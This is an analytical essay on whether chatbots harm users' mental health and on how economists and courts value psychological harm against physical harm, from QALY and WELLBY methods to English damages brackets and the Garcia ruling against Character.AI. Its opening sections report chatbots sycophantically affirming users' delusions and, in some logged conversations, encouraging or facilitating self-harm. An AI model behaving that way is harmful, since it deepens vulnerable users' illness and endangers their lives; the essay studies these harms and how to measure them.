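There is little evidence that chatbots start crises in healthy people. The best case report, *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026), describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then for personal matters. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He went into hospital, and seven months after leaving he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

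Østergaard ruled out drugs and found no sign of physical illness, which makes the case hard to dismiss. But many people have a first episode of mania in their twenties, and mania can make someone write for hours. The man's heavy chatbot use could have been an early symptom as well as a cause. Chatbots also have hundreds of millions of users, so some will fall ill during a period of heavy use by coincidence.

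The claim that chatbots worsen delusions has better support. The Vanderbilt raters found amplification far more often than new illness, chatbots repeatedly affirm false beliefs in the chat logs, and a psychiatrist would expect affirmation to make a delusion harder to give up. A literature review, *The Parallel Consultation*, objects that this evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The review is right if "establish" means ruling out every other explanation, because nobody knows how these patients would have fared without a chatbot. But several kinds of imperfect evidence point the same way, and it would be surprising if constant agreement never made a delusion worse.

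A chatbot may also be only one of several causes. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors concluded that the chatbot contributed to a patient's decline but was not the main cause of the psychosis.

The evidence that chatbots increase the risk of suicide is weaker. It consists mostly of individual cases, including those in lawsuits over deaths, and examples of very bad replies. Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of them, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. Giving a suicidal person encouragement or practical help increases the danger, though nobody can tell from a transcript how many of those people would otherwise have been safe.

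In the same logs, chatbots neither discouraged self-harm nor suggested outside support in more than four in ten cases. Panellists in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* said that ChatGPT and Gemini are good at sharing mental health resources, but that chatbots don't consistently recognise a crisis. Safeguards outside the conversation can fail too. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on alerts that never reached the parents of teenagers at risk.

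Whether a chatbot's failure to help counts as a harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If she would have told nobody anyway, the chatbot didn't take any help away from her, but it did if talking to it made her less likely to tell her friend. And if OpenAI could reasonably have built a version that persuaded her to tell someone, she was worse off than with that version, whatever she would have done without a chatbot. Her death doesn't show which of these is true.

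### Users whom chatbots help

Some people say that a chatbot kept them alive, including the 30 Replika users whom critics of liability often cite. It is plausible that a patient reply at three in the morning sometimes helps a person survive the night. But researchers can't work out from these accounts how many lives chatbots have saved, or from the transcripts of people who died how many deaths they have caused, because nobody, including the people who say they were saved, knows for certain what would have happened without the chatbot.

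Chatbots may prevent some suicides, so a study of suicide rates detects only their net effect. If chatbots contributed to 2,000 deaths a year and prevented 2,000 others, users and non-users would die by suicide at the same rate, and a ban would not reduce total deaths. But a design that avoided half of the harmful conversations and kept the helpful ones would save 1,000 people a year, so a finding of no net effect would not excuse a company that could have used that design.

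### Data that would settle the matter

AI companies have users' conversations but usually don't learn what happened to the users. Someone who stops using their account may have died or switched to a competitor. Health registers record deaths and hospital admissions but not what people typed to a chatbot. Answering the main questions requires linking these two sets of records, with users' consent and strict privacy protection.

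Small versions of this are under way. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The order of events would be especially informative. If patients' certainty was usually steady until the chatbot agreed with them and then rose, that would be evidence for the loop. If they were already fully convinced when they first mentioned the belief, it would look more like they were using the chatbot to express an illness they already had.

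A staged release would be a stronger test. A company could give a less sycophantic model to a randomly chosen half of its users a few months before the rest, then compare psychiatric admissions in the two halves.

Psychiatric admissions and hospital treatment for self-harm are better outcomes to study than suicide, because they are more common. In a country of six million people, roughly the size of Denmark, where half the population uses chatbots, each half would have about 300 suicides a year at the rate assumed above. Researchers could reliably detect only a rise of about a quarter or more. If 200 in every 100,000 people needed hospital treatment for self-harm each year, each half would have 6,000 cases, enough to detect a rise of 5%. Following people for several years would make smaller rises detectable for both outcomes.

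Companies could publish some useful data without linking any records. For each new model, OpenAI could use the same method to report the share of users with signs of psychosis or suicidal planning, and say how often clinicians agree with its classifications. It could also follow the same users over time and report how many began to show these signs after months without any, and how many stopped. Those figures wouldn't prove what caused the change. But if new signs of psychosis became much rarer among similar users whenever a less sycophantic model replaced an older one, it would be hard to argue that the chatbot made no difference.

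## How psychological harm is priced against physical harm and money

Even if researchers knew how many people chatbots had made depressed, a regulator would still have to decide how much a year of depression matters compared with a broken leg or the theft of £5,000. American courts mostly leave the figure to a jury. Economists can ask people what they would pay to avoid each loss, ask them to choose between states of health, or measure how satisfied people are with their lives after the loss. These methods can rank the same two conditions very differently, so an official can discount psychological harm without meaning to by picking a particular method.

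### Willingness to pay

Suppose 1,000 people would each pay £20 for something that cut their risk of a year of depression by 1 in 1,000. Together they would pay £20,000 and could expect to prevent one case, which gives the price of a case:

price of one case = payment per person ÷ cut in risk = £20 ÷ 0.001 = £20,000

Economists can estimate how much people would pay to avoid depression and how much they would pay to avoid a broken leg, then compare the two amounts. Sometimes they can infer what people would pay for something from what they buy. For example, they can use house prices to estimate roughly how much buyers will pay to live near a park. People can't buy a year without depression, so researchers usually have to ask them what they would pay for one.

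Surveys that ask people what they would pay to avoid a harm are not very reliable. Dolan (2011) notes in *Using Happiness to Value Health* that the sums people name vary with things that shouldn't affect them, and that the rich can offer more than the poor for the same relief. Someone with £200 left at the end of the month can't offer £500 to be rid of panic attacks, however bad they are. In *The Green Book (2026)*, its manual for judging public spending, the UK Treasury tells officials to rely on such surveys only when they have no robust evidence from people's actual choices.

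These problems affect physical harm too, but slow relational harm is also hard to price because people can only offer money to avoid a loss they foresee. The woman who later lost touch with her friends would probably have paid to keep the chatbot during her first month with it.

### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists mostly avoid pricing health directly in money. They give each state of health a weight, with 1 for full health and 0 for death, and multiply it by time:

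QALYs = weight × years × people

Two years at a weight of 0.5 equal one QALY. The number of QALYs depends on the weights, which usually come from members of the public imagining conditions that many of them have never had.

In the time trade-off method, a researcher asks someone to imagine living for ten years with some difficulty walking and then dying, and to say how many years in full health would be just as good. If the answer is 8.5, the weight for that state is 8.5 ÷ 10, or 0.85. In the standard gamble method, people choose between living in the poor state for certain and taking a gamble that brings either full health or immediate death. If someone finds the two options equally good when the chance of full health is 85%, the weight is also 0.85.

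Researchers can't ask about every possible combination of symptoms. The British system that Dolan describes uses a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has three levels, which makes 243 possible states. In the 1990s, researchers had about 3,000 people value a selection of these states, then used the answers to estimate a deduction for each problem. The Paul-Martini-Stiftung, a German medical foundation, has published slides that list the deductions. Any departure from full health costs 0.081, some problems walking cost another 0.069, and moderate anxiety or depression costs another 0.071. So the weights for people with only one of these problems are:

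- some problems walking: 1 − 0.081 − 0.069 = 0.850
- moderate anxiety or depression: 1 − 0.081 − 0.071 = 0.848

The public was willing to give up about a year and a half out of ten to avoid either one.

None of the five questions is about friends. The isolated woman can walk, wash, work and shop, so before she became depressed she would probably have scored a perfect 1.

### Disability weights

Disability weights run the other way, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Researchers use them to calculate disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, which measure health lost:

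DALYs = years lost to early death + (disability weight × years lived with the condition)

Someone who spends six months with a condition weighted 0.4, and doesn't die early, loses 0.2 DALYs.

The best-known weights come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) coordinates. Its researchers read people short descriptions of two patients and ask which one is healthier. The more people agree, the further apart the researchers place the two conditions. Thousands of these choices give the order of the conditions and the distances between them. Further questions, in which people compare preventing deaths with preventing illnesses, fix where the conditions fall between 0 and 1.

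The weights below date from the study's 2013 round, and its researchers have kept using them in later rounds.

| Condition | Disability weight |
|---|---|
| Severe depression | 0.658 |
| Severe anxiety | 0.523 |
| Moderate depression | 0.396 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, treated | 0.296 |
| Severe low back pain, without leg pain | 0.272 |
| Blindness | 0.187 |
| Mild depression | 0.145 |
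| Moderate anxiety | 0.133 |
| Broken lower leg or ankle, in the short term | 0.050 |
| Loss of one leg, treated | 0.039 |
| Mild anxiety | 0.030 |

The weights in this table show no obvious discount on psychological harm, which is evidence against the claim that health economists systematically trivialise mental illness. Moderate depression has twice the weight of blindness and ten times that of a lost leg. These weights also make mental illness a large item in global health statistics, at 171 million DALYs in 2023 according to HealthDay's *Considerable health burden imposed by mental health disorders in 2023*.

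Pinsent (2024), in *Does a DALY approach underrate the badness of mental illness?*, argues that the weights are still too low. People who compare patients' health may not think of misery as unhealthy in the way an infection is. The weights for terminal illness somewhat support this suspicion, because the weight is 0.540 with pain relief and only 0.029 higher with constant untreated pain. Dying in agony seems unlikely to be so little worse than dying in comfort, so people were probably judging how ill the patients were instead of how much they suffered.

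Patients' own ratings are better evidence. People with an illness usually rate it about as severely as the general public does, or less so, but depression is an exception. Pinsent cites a 2009 study by Pyne and colleagues in which depressed patients rated depression as worse than the public did, by about 20% on Pinsent's calculation. Raising IHME's average weight of about 0.27 by 20% gives 0.32. Pinsent then adds 0.066 for the higher risk of suicide, for a total of 0.39, 44% above IHME's figure.

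The first step is more persuasive than the second. The Global Burden of Disease study counts suicides separately, as self-harm, so using Pinsent's weight to calculate the total burden would count those deaths twice. A 20% gap is worth correcting, but it is much smaller than the gaps found in measures of life satisfaction.

### WELLBYs

With WELLBYs, researchers don't ask anybody to imagine an illness. They ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, then compare those who have a condition with similar people who don't. Each point lost for a year is one WELLBY, which officials can turn into money:

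cost = fall in life satisfaction × people × years × value of one WELLBY

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for one year at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices. In the guidance's example, a policy that raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years is worth 0.2 × 2 × £13,000 = £5,200 per person, with a range of £4,000 to £6,400.

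The Treasury kept the WELLBY in the 2026 edition of the Green Book, which refers officials to separate well-being guidance for its value. That value is £13,000 in 2019 prices, and the price year is easy to overlook. If prices had risen by 30% since 2019, the same WELLBY would be worth £16,900, and comparing the old figure with a current hospital bill would make the psychological harm look too small.

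The money value is less independent of the older methods than it seems. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper* sets the low end of the range to be as consistent as possible with the official value of a QALY, and bases the high end on research into what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. The value of a point in pounds therefore still depends on what people say they want, although the comparison between two harms depends only on what people with those harms report about their lives.

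The Treasury's guidance also shows that the two methods can give different values for harms unrelated to mental illness. Researchers working for a British water company estimated the cost of floods in its customers' homes and gardens. When sewage flooded a garden or other outdoor area, the well-being method gave a cost of £16,375 per property, while asking people about avoiding a hypothetical flood gave £7,200. The well-being figure was also higher for the other two kinds of flood. A gap between the two methods therefore doesn't by itself show prejudice against psychological harm, because people may be bad at imagining many kinds of trouble.

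### Expected and reported well-being

The main evidence of a discount comes from comparing these methods. Dolan and Metcalfe (2012), in *Valuing Health*, compared the weights the public gives to health problems with the well-being of people who have them. According to the summary in the Happier Lives Institute's *The measurement of wellbeing* (2019), people would give up about 15% of their remaining years to avoid some difficulty walking, and the same share to avoid moderate anxiety or depression. But anxiety or depression was associated with a loss of life satisfaction ten times as large as that for difficulty walking, and a loss in daily mood 18 times as large.

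Dolan's earlier monograph gives detailed results from a survey of 1,173 Americans. The table compares them with the British public's choices, with both measures of well-being converted to a 0-to-10 scale. The well-being figures are adjusted for income, age, work and marriage.

| Problem | Years given up out of ten to avoid it | Difference in life satisfaction | Difference in yesterday's mood |
|---|---|---|---|
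| Some problems walking | 1.5 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Some problems with usual activities | 1.2 | −0.18 | −0.26 |
| Moderate pain or discomfort | 2.0 | −0.21 | −0.47 |
| Moderate anxiety or depression | 1.5 | −1.34 | −1.82 |

The monetary value placed on each harm depends heavily on the method. If a QALY is worth, say, £70,000, a year of walking problems and a year of moderate anxiety or depression each cost about £10,500. If a WELLBY is worth £13,000, the year of walking problems costs £2,080 and the year of anxiety or depression costs £17,420.

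The exact ratio is not very reliable because the estimate for walking problems is so imprecise. The true difference could be anywhere from zero to almost half a point, and dividing by a number close to zero can produce almost any ratio. But even at half a point, walking problems would be associated with less than half the loss in life satisfaction associated with anxiety or depression. The comparison also combines British people's choices with Americans' life satisfaction, although nationality alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

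The result for mood is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured mood by asking people how sad, worried, stressed, depressed, happy and calm they had felt the day before. People who report anxiety or depression on a health questionnaire will score badly on those questions almost by definition.

Another problem is that anxious or depressed people may differ from others in ways that would lower their satisfaction anyway. Dolan's British data help with this because many of the 19,230 respondents answered twice, five years apart, so the researchers could compare people with themselves. In the ordinary analysis, the worst level of mental health went with a loss of 2.1 points and the worst level of physical functioning with a loss of only 0.1. When the researchers compared the same people over time, the losses were 1.5 and 0.9 points. The loss for mental health was still larger, but less than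 twice as large.

In the British data, Dolan found that mental health had about the same weight in people's choices as in their reported satisfaction, but that people overrated physical functioning and pain. The public's main mistake may therefore be dreading disability too much, rather than dismissing mental illness. Mental harm is still undervalued relative to physical harm, but the two errors call for different corrections. If people overrate physical harm, a regulator with a fixed budget should move some of it from physical to mental harm, whereas someone setting a monetary value on each should lower the value for physical harm.

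### Telling people the facts

If people give mental illness too little weight because they misjudge what it is like, telling them what it is like should change their choices. In *Sick but satisfied* (2013), Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya added levels of satisfaction to the descriptions in a time trade-off. Murphy, Boyce and colleagues later ran a randomised trial with 1,259 people in the UK. Everyone read descriptions of three moderate problems: anxiety or depression, difficulty with self-care, and pain or discomfort. One group got only the usual description of how each problem limits a person. The researchers also told a second group how much each problem lowers life satisfaction, and a third how much it affects daily mood.

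People who had seen the figures for life satisfaction were 13.4% more likely to choose anxiety or depression as the worst of the three, and those who had seen the figures for mood were 13.9% more likely. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the information must have caused the shift.

The trial is good evidence that some of the public's low weighting comes from ignorance rather than a settled view about what matters. But some participants may have taken the figures as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. The trial also shows only which problem people would most like to avoid, not how many years they would give up to avoid it, so nobody can use it to correct a QALY weight. Dolan co-authored both this trial and the comparison with Metcalfe, so replications by an unconnected team would be useful.

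### Hedonic adaptation

People overestimate how much disability lowers well-being. The usual explanation is hedonic adaptation, the return of well-being towards its earlier level after a change. Someone who imagines losing a leg thinks about the operation, the shock and the first attempt at stairs, but not about an ordinary day six years later, when they would mostly be thinking about work.

Suppose an injury lowers a man's life satisfaction by 2 points in the first year and by 1 point in each of the next four. He loses 6 WELLBYs over the five years. Someone who imagined the first year's loss continuing unchanged would expect him to lose 10.

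Adaptation is usually incomplete. Dolan cites a 1978 study in which people with paralysed legs were still less happy after a year than people without the injury, though happier than outsiders would expect. Later surveys that followed people over time also found that people recovered only partly, and that those with severe disabilities recovered less.

Dolan thinks mental illness is harder to adapt to than physical disability because it often takes up more of a person's attention. Walking with a cane is a "part-time" problem, which a person can forget about over dinner. Many mental illnesses are "full-time". Anxiety consists largely of attention to threats, so an anxious person can't easily adapt by turning their attention elsewhere. Depression can also take away the pleasure in friends, food and work that helps an injured person recover. This explains convincingly why people might adapt less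 to mental illness, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence that people adapt to disability. Chronic pain, which is physical, is also hard to ignore.

Even if people never get used to a mental illness, it can do less total harm than a lasting physical problem, because people recover from many mental illnesses. Using the American figures, six months of moderate anxiety or depression is a loss of 1.34 × 0.5 = 0.67 WELLBYs, while thirty years of some difficulty walking is a loss of 0.16 × 30 = 4.8. A comparison that covers only one year will exaggerate the importance of short mental illnesses, even if its figures are accurate.

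Some philosophers and economists object to counting adaptation at all, because giving disabled people lower priority when they have learned to live well seems to punish them for coping. Dolan replies that spending money on people who have adapted leaves less for people who haven't and are suffering more. That is a good reply when both groups seek relief from the same budget. It is much less convincing when someone has caused the harm, since a driver who paralyses a cyclist shouldn't owe less because the cyclist turned out to be resilient.

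### How far to trust life satisfaction

People may use well-being scales differently, so that one person's 6 is another's 8. The Happier Lives Institute, which campaigns for the use of well-being data, argues that such differences mostly cancel out in large groups. It cites a study in which immigrants to Canada from more than 100 countries gave answers similar to those of other Canadians, wherever they had come from. It also disputes the concern that disabled people who seem to recover have only lowered their standards, arguing that people would then appear to adapt to everything, which they don't.

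Pinsent is more doubtful. Introverts and extroverts may describe the same feeling with different numbers, and people pick 0, 5 and 10 suspiciously often. The Treasury's method also assumes that a move from 3 to 4 is worth the same as a move from 7 to 8, but Pinsent suspects that the difference between 1 and 3 is larger than the difference between 6 and 8. If so, WELLBYs give too little weight to the most miserable people, many of whom are mentally ill, and correcting this would widen the gap between mental and physical harm.

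Depression may bias answers in the opposite direction. A depressed woman asked about her life as a whole may judge her marriage and career more harshly than she would have a year earlier, although neither has changed. Part of the drop in her answer is accurate, since the bleak view is much of what makes depression bad. But if her answer falls by 3 points when her days are only 2 points worse, a WELLBY count will overstate her loss by half. Questions about recent feelings would reduce the problem, but they can end up measuring depression twice, as the American survey shows. Ratings by relatives, or by the patients themselves after they recover, would be a better check.

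The QALY's defect could also lie in the questionnaire. *Subjective wellbeing versus utility*, a working paper, reports that the EQ-5D explains people's well-being poorly, while the AQoL-8D, a longer questionnaire with more psychological and social content, explains it fully. Its results suggest that health economists could keep using the public's choices if the questionnaire described mental and social life properly, which would be a much smaller reform than replacing QALYs. But the AQoL-8D asks about happiness, coping and relationships, so it is unsurprising that its scores match people's satisfaction with life.

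The remaining objection is that preferences deserve respect even when they don't predict happiness. Taxpayers fund health services partly as insurance, and they may reasonably want to insure against losing a leg even if they know they would adapt. Some people also value independence for its own sake. This is a strong reason not to discard the public's choices, but it applies best to informed choices. The Murphy trial suggests that some of the choices behind present weights were made without accurate information. A cautious official could calculate the cost of a harm with both methods and treat the answer as firm only where they agree.

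### The price of loneliness

No standard weight or price exists for the loss of a friend. The nearest thing is the cost of loneliness, and published estimates differ greatly because they count different losses:

- In 2017, the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, estimated that loneliness costs UK employers £2.5 billion a year, mostly because of staff turnover.
- In the same year AARP, an American organisation for older people, and its academic partners estimated that social isolation among older adults adds about $6.7 billion a year to spending by Medicare, the public health insurer.
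- In 2020, the consultancy Simetrica-Jacobs estimated for the British government that severe loneliness costs about £9,900 per person per year. Most of that was the loss of well-being itself, with small amounts for health and work.

The first two estimates measure what loneliness costs employers and insurers, and neither includes the experience of being lonely. The isolated woman still goes to work and hasn't seen a doctor, so she would add nothing to either total. The third comes much closer to pricing her loss, but it is based on a correlation, so £9,900 is too high if unhappiness also makes people lonely.

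Suppose a chatbot user loses her friends, and her life satisfaction falls from 7 to 6.5 for a year. The Treasury values one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year (a WELLBY) at £13,000, so her loss is worth £6,500. If four friends miss her and each is 0.1 points less satisfied for the year, they lose another 0.4 WELLBYs, worth £5,200. A broken friendship always involves a second person, whereas a broken leg mostly hurts one. An analyst who surveys only chatbot users will therefore leave out the friends' losses.

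If the chatbot comforts her so well that her answer stays at 7, her own part of the price falls to zero, although she has just as few friends as before. Whether that is right depends on what well-being is. In a separate article, Dolan and Metcalfe describe three accounts of it and call all three important for public policy. On the first, only mental states count, so she has lost nothing. On the second, well-being consists in getting what one wants, so she has lost something if she would still choose her friends over the chatbot. On the third, some things are good for people however they feel about them, and almost everyone counts friendship as one of those things.

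The third account best explains why many people find her situation sad even if she doesn't. It is also the easiest to abuse, because an official who values friendship for its own sake could tell a contented hermit that he is badly off. The second account avoids much of this problem by letting her decide. Researchers could ask former heavy users, some time after they cut down, whether the comfort they got was worth the friendships they lost. Their answers would be imperfect but would capture a judgment that a question about life satisfaction can miss.

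British officials can take such losses into account without pricing them. In the 2026 Green Book, the Treasury gives no price for effects on family relationships and refers officials to a separate checklist, the Family Test. It also suggests calculating how much an unpriced benefit would have to be worth to justify a proposal's cost. Suppose a rule on companion design would cost companies £2 million a year and keep 1,000 people from losing a close friend. The rule would be worth its cost if each friendship were worth at least £2,000, which officials could judge without knowing a friendship's exact value.

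## What courts award for emotional distress, and the chatbot cases so far

English judges award about as much for moderate psychiatric injuries as for comparable physical ones, but less for the most severe psychiatric injuries. American juries can award large sums for psychological harm, though some states then reduce them under caps with exceptions only for physical injuries. No jury is known to have set damages for a chatbot user's distress, so the nearest guide is a 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube.

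### English brackets

Judges in England and Wales start from the Judicial College Guidelines, which sort injuries into brackets based on past awards. The brackets cover pain, suffering and lost enjoyment of life, and claimants can also recover lost earnings and the cost of care. Folan, Allchorne and Fuller (2026), in *18th edition of Judicial College Guidelines published*, stress that the brackets are not binding, but judges rely on them widely.

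The physical figures below come from Keoghs' *Judicial College Guidelines 18th edition* (2026) and, for the back injury, from Exchange Chambers' *Judicial College Guidelines (18th Edition)*. The psychiatric figures are estimates that add the general 8.26% rise for inflation to the previous edition's brackets, which an employment tribunal set out in *Dr Turton v Mid Kent College* (2025). Clyde & Co's *New 18th edition of Judicial College Guidelines for general damages* lists only epilepsy, abuse and miscarriage as exceptions to that rise.

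| Injury | Bracket |
|---|---|
| Tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) | £428,850–£533,720 |
| Paraplegia (paralysis of the legs) | £289,420–£375,540 |
| Loss of one leg below the knee | £129,440–£175,690 |
| Established epilepsy | £72,440–£198,320 |
| Severe psychiatric injury | about £72,400–£152,900 |
| Moderately severe psychiatric injury | about £25,200–£72,400 |
| Moderate psychiatric injury | about £7,700–£25,200 |
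| Back injury lasting 17 months | £5,750–£10,420 |

Near the bottom of the table, there is little sign that psychiatric injuries receive lower awards than physical ones. A moderate psychiatric injury is one that has improved markedly by the time of the hearing and has a good prognosis. The award for it is at least as high as for a back injury that took 17 months to heal. The comparison is rough because the hearing may take place one year after the injury or five years after it.

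Among the worst injuries, awards for psychiatric harm are lower than those for physical harm. The midpoint of the severe psychiatric bracket is about three-quarters of the midpoint for losing a leg below the knee. By contrast, in the disability weights that health economists use, severe depression is about 17 times as bad as the treated loss of a leg. The severe bracket requires serious problems in coping with life and work, and a poor prognosis, so it does not cover people who are likely to recover soon.

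This could mean that judges award too little for mental illness or too much for lost legs. Dolan's findings on how the public misjudges disability make the second explanation plausible. An award for a lost leg also covers the accident and the operations, which a long-term disability weight leaves out. Whichever error is larger, awards for severe mental illness look too low relative to awards for lost legs.

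Courts have gone higher in some abuse cases. In one decision under the new edition, a judge awarded £135,000 for psychiatric injury and £25,000 for injury to feelings and aggravated damages, according to Clyde & Co's *EWJ v TVP*. The psychiatric award alone falls within the bracket for a lost leg. The editors have raised the bottom of the severe abuse bracket by about 18%, from £109,830 to £129,920. Keoghs' *Damages in abuse claims* interprets this as further recognition of long-term psychiatric effects.

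When judges value a psychiatric injury, they consider how it has affected the claimant's relationships with family and friends. If the isolated woman from the earlier example became ill and won her case, any friendships she lost because of the illness would increase her award. Friendships she lost before becoming ill probably would not, because she had not yet suffered an injury in the legal sense.

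### Distress without a diagnosis

English law compensates people for "injury to feelings" caused by discrimination. This includes upset, anxiety, humiliation and unhappiness, and the claimant needs no psychiatric diagnosis. *Vento bands presidential guidance April 2026 addendum* (Clarke and Walker, 2026) sets the current bands at £1,300 to £12,600 for less serious cases, up to £37,700 for the middle band and up to £62,900 for the most serious cases, with more possible in exceptional ones.

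Turton, a psychology lecturer, suffered about six months of harassment at work, including a colleague's mockery of her disabilities, and then lost her job through discrimination. The tribunal placed the case towards the top of the middle band and awarded £29,000 for injury to feelings. It kept this award lower because it was making a separate one for psychiatric injury and didn't want to compensate her twice for the same suffering.

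So English judges can set damages for distress that no doctor has diagnosed, though the same distress would bring no damages in an ordinary negligence claim. The difference depends on whether the law treats the defendant's conduct as a wrong against a person's feelings, much more than on how hard those feelings are to measure.

Compensation for psychological harm is least generous after road accidents. According to the government's *The whiplash tariff and guidance on minor psychological injuries*, people who suffer only shock or travel anxiety after a crash get no compensation. Under the 2021 tariff, a minor psychological injury added just £95 to the £3,005 payable for a whiplash injury lasting 15 to 18 months. But the tariff also lowers awards for neck and back injuries. Exchange Chambers puts the award for an injury lasting that long at about £3,000 under the tariff, compared with at least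 £5,750 under the guidelines. Parliament wanted to reduce small motor claims of every kind, so the tariff is weak evidence of a special bias against psychological harm.

Another official scale gives more weight to mental illness. *Eligibility for injury payments*, a British government tariff, lists £27,000 for a permanent, seriously disabling mental injury and £6,200 for the permanent loss of a handgrip through nerve damage.

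### American juries and caps

American judges don't give juries such brackets and usually ask only for a reasonable sum. In *Valuing Life and Limb in Tort* (1989), Bovbjerg, Sloan and Blumstein found that the severity of an injury explained only about two-fifths of the variation in awards, so two people with similar injuries could receive very different amounts.

Such studies are less helpful for distress because of how they usually measure severity. Researchers often use a nine-level scale from the insurance industry that puts death at the top and "emotional only" at the bottom, below cuts and bruises. A bad fright and a year of despair both go into the lowest level. If a jury awards more for emotional harm than for bruises, the award looks erratic, even though the jury may have judged the suffering correctly.

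Experiments with mock jurors avoid this problem by asking people how bad they think an injury is. *Explaining "Pain and Suffering" Awards* (Wissler et al., 1997) found that people awarded more when they thought an injury caused greater mental suffering and disability. This suggests that jurors take mental suffering seriously when they value an injury, but it doesn't show how they would treat a claimant with no physical injury.

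Many state legislatures cap noneconomic damages, the part of an award that covers pain and distress rather than bills and lost wages. Pace, Golinelli and Zakaras (2004), in *Capping Non-Economic Awards in Medical Malpractice Trials*, studied 257 verdicts that California patients won between 1995 and 1999. The state's $250,000 cap reduced the award in 45% of them and cut the total that defendants owed by 30%.

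A cap on damages for suffering can disadvantage people claiming emotional distress even if its wording treats mental and physical injuries alike. Suppose two people each win $1 million for suffering, which the cap reduces to $250,000. One also wins $20,000 for therapy bills, and the other wins $2 million for hospital bills and lost wages. The first keeps $270,000 of $1.02 million, or 26%, while the second keeps $2.25 million of $3 million, or 75%.

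In most injury cases, Ohio limits noneconomic damages to $250,000 or three times the economic loss, whichever is greater, up to $350,000 per person. The limit does not apply to permanent and substantial physical deformity, the loss of a limb or organ system, or a permanent physical injury that prevents self-care. The statute has no exception for mental illness, however disabling.

In *Brandt v. Pompa* (2022), a woman sued a man who had sexually abused her when she was a child. A jury awarded $20 million for her suffering from the abuse that took place after Ohio's damages cap became law, and the trial judge cut that to $250,000. Ohio's Supreme Court held the cap unconstitutional in her case because it made no exception for permanent and severe psychological injury. The decision concerned people suing the criminals who abused them as children, so it probably wouldn't help a chatbot user.

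Ohio's statute is the clearest example of the law giving psychological harm less weight when damages are awarded. By then the jury has accepted the evidence and valued the loss, so doubts about fraud or causation can't justify treating severe psychological injury differently from severe physical injury. A court could ask for a psychiatrist's evidence of permanent disability, just as it asks for a surgeon's, which is a response to any legislator who argues that exceptions for physical injury are easier to apply.

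US federal law can rule out damages for emotional distress, even for people who have suffered a recognised legal wrong. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), a deaf and legally blind woman sued a clinic that had refused to provide a sign-language interpreter. The Supreme Court held that she could not recover these damages under the federal anti-discrimination laws she relied on. An English court could have used the bands for injury to feelings to set an award.

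### Should damages follow adaptation?

*Illusory Losses* (Sunstein, 2008) argues that juries are likely to award too much for injuries to which people adapt, such as a lost limb, and too little for those to which they don't, such as chronic pain and mental illness. This is because a trial makes jurors concentrate on what the plaintiff has lost, and not on whether the plaintiff's well-being will recover.

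In *Hedonic Adaptation and the Settlement of Civil Lawsuits*, Bronsteen, Buccafusco and Masur (2008) argue that because a lawsuit can take years, a plaintiff who has largely adapted to an injury by then may settle for less than they would have demanded at the start. A plaintiff who has not adapted does not have this reason to lower the demand. In later work on happiness and law, they also argue that jurors misjudge how long the effects of different injuries last.

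Both arguments support higher awards for lasting depression or anxiety, at least compared with awards for disabilities to which people adapt. But a jury would need evidence about how long the plaintiff's depression was likely to continue, and that evidence will sometimes reduce the award.

Sunstein thinks courts should compensate people for lost capabilities as well as lost happiness. Someone who loses a leg may deserve compensation for what they can no longer do, even if they are as happy as before. Relational harm can involve the same kind of loss. The isolated woman might feel content with her chatbot and still have lost the ability to call on a friend, but no American court would currently pay her for it.

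In *Hedonic Damages, Hedonic Adaptation, and Disability*, Bagenstos and Schlanger (2007) object to tying disability awards to happiness in this way. They accept that most people with disabilities live enjoyable lives, and they oppose awards for the enjoyment that disability supposedly takes away. Their main concern is that such awards portray disability as a tragedy and draw attention away from the barriers that society creates, rather than that juries get the size of the loss wrong. Courts could still compensate people for physical pain, medical care and help with living.

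This argument fits depression less well than paralysis. A ramp can remove much of the disadvantage of using a wheelchair, but no change to a building removes despair, which is itself the injury. Part of the argument still applies, because a lawyer seeking a large award has reason to present a depressed client as permanently damaged. That could reinforce prejudice against people with mental illness and discourage the client from expecting to recover.

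In *Pain and Suffering Awards: They Shouldn't Be (Just) about Pain and Suffering*, Ubel and Loewenstein (2008) reject adaptation as the measure for a different reason. They argue that people care about independence, meaning and the range of things they can do, as well as their mood. On this view, someone who loses a leg can deserve a large award even if they are cheerful. Someone with severe depression can deserve one too, because depression damages nearly all of these things. But this view gives no reason to award more for depression than for a lost leg, whereas Sunstein's might.

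Sunstein has the stronger argument on one point, that a jury shouldn't guess how an injury feels when it could hear evidence from people who have lived with it. That evidence would correct mistakes about suffering, and courts could still recognize other losses. It would probably help claimants with lasting depression most.

### The ruling in Garcia

The most important American ruling on a chatbot came on 20 May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. Sewell Setzer's mother had sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over his death. Judges at that stage assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what caused Setzer's death.

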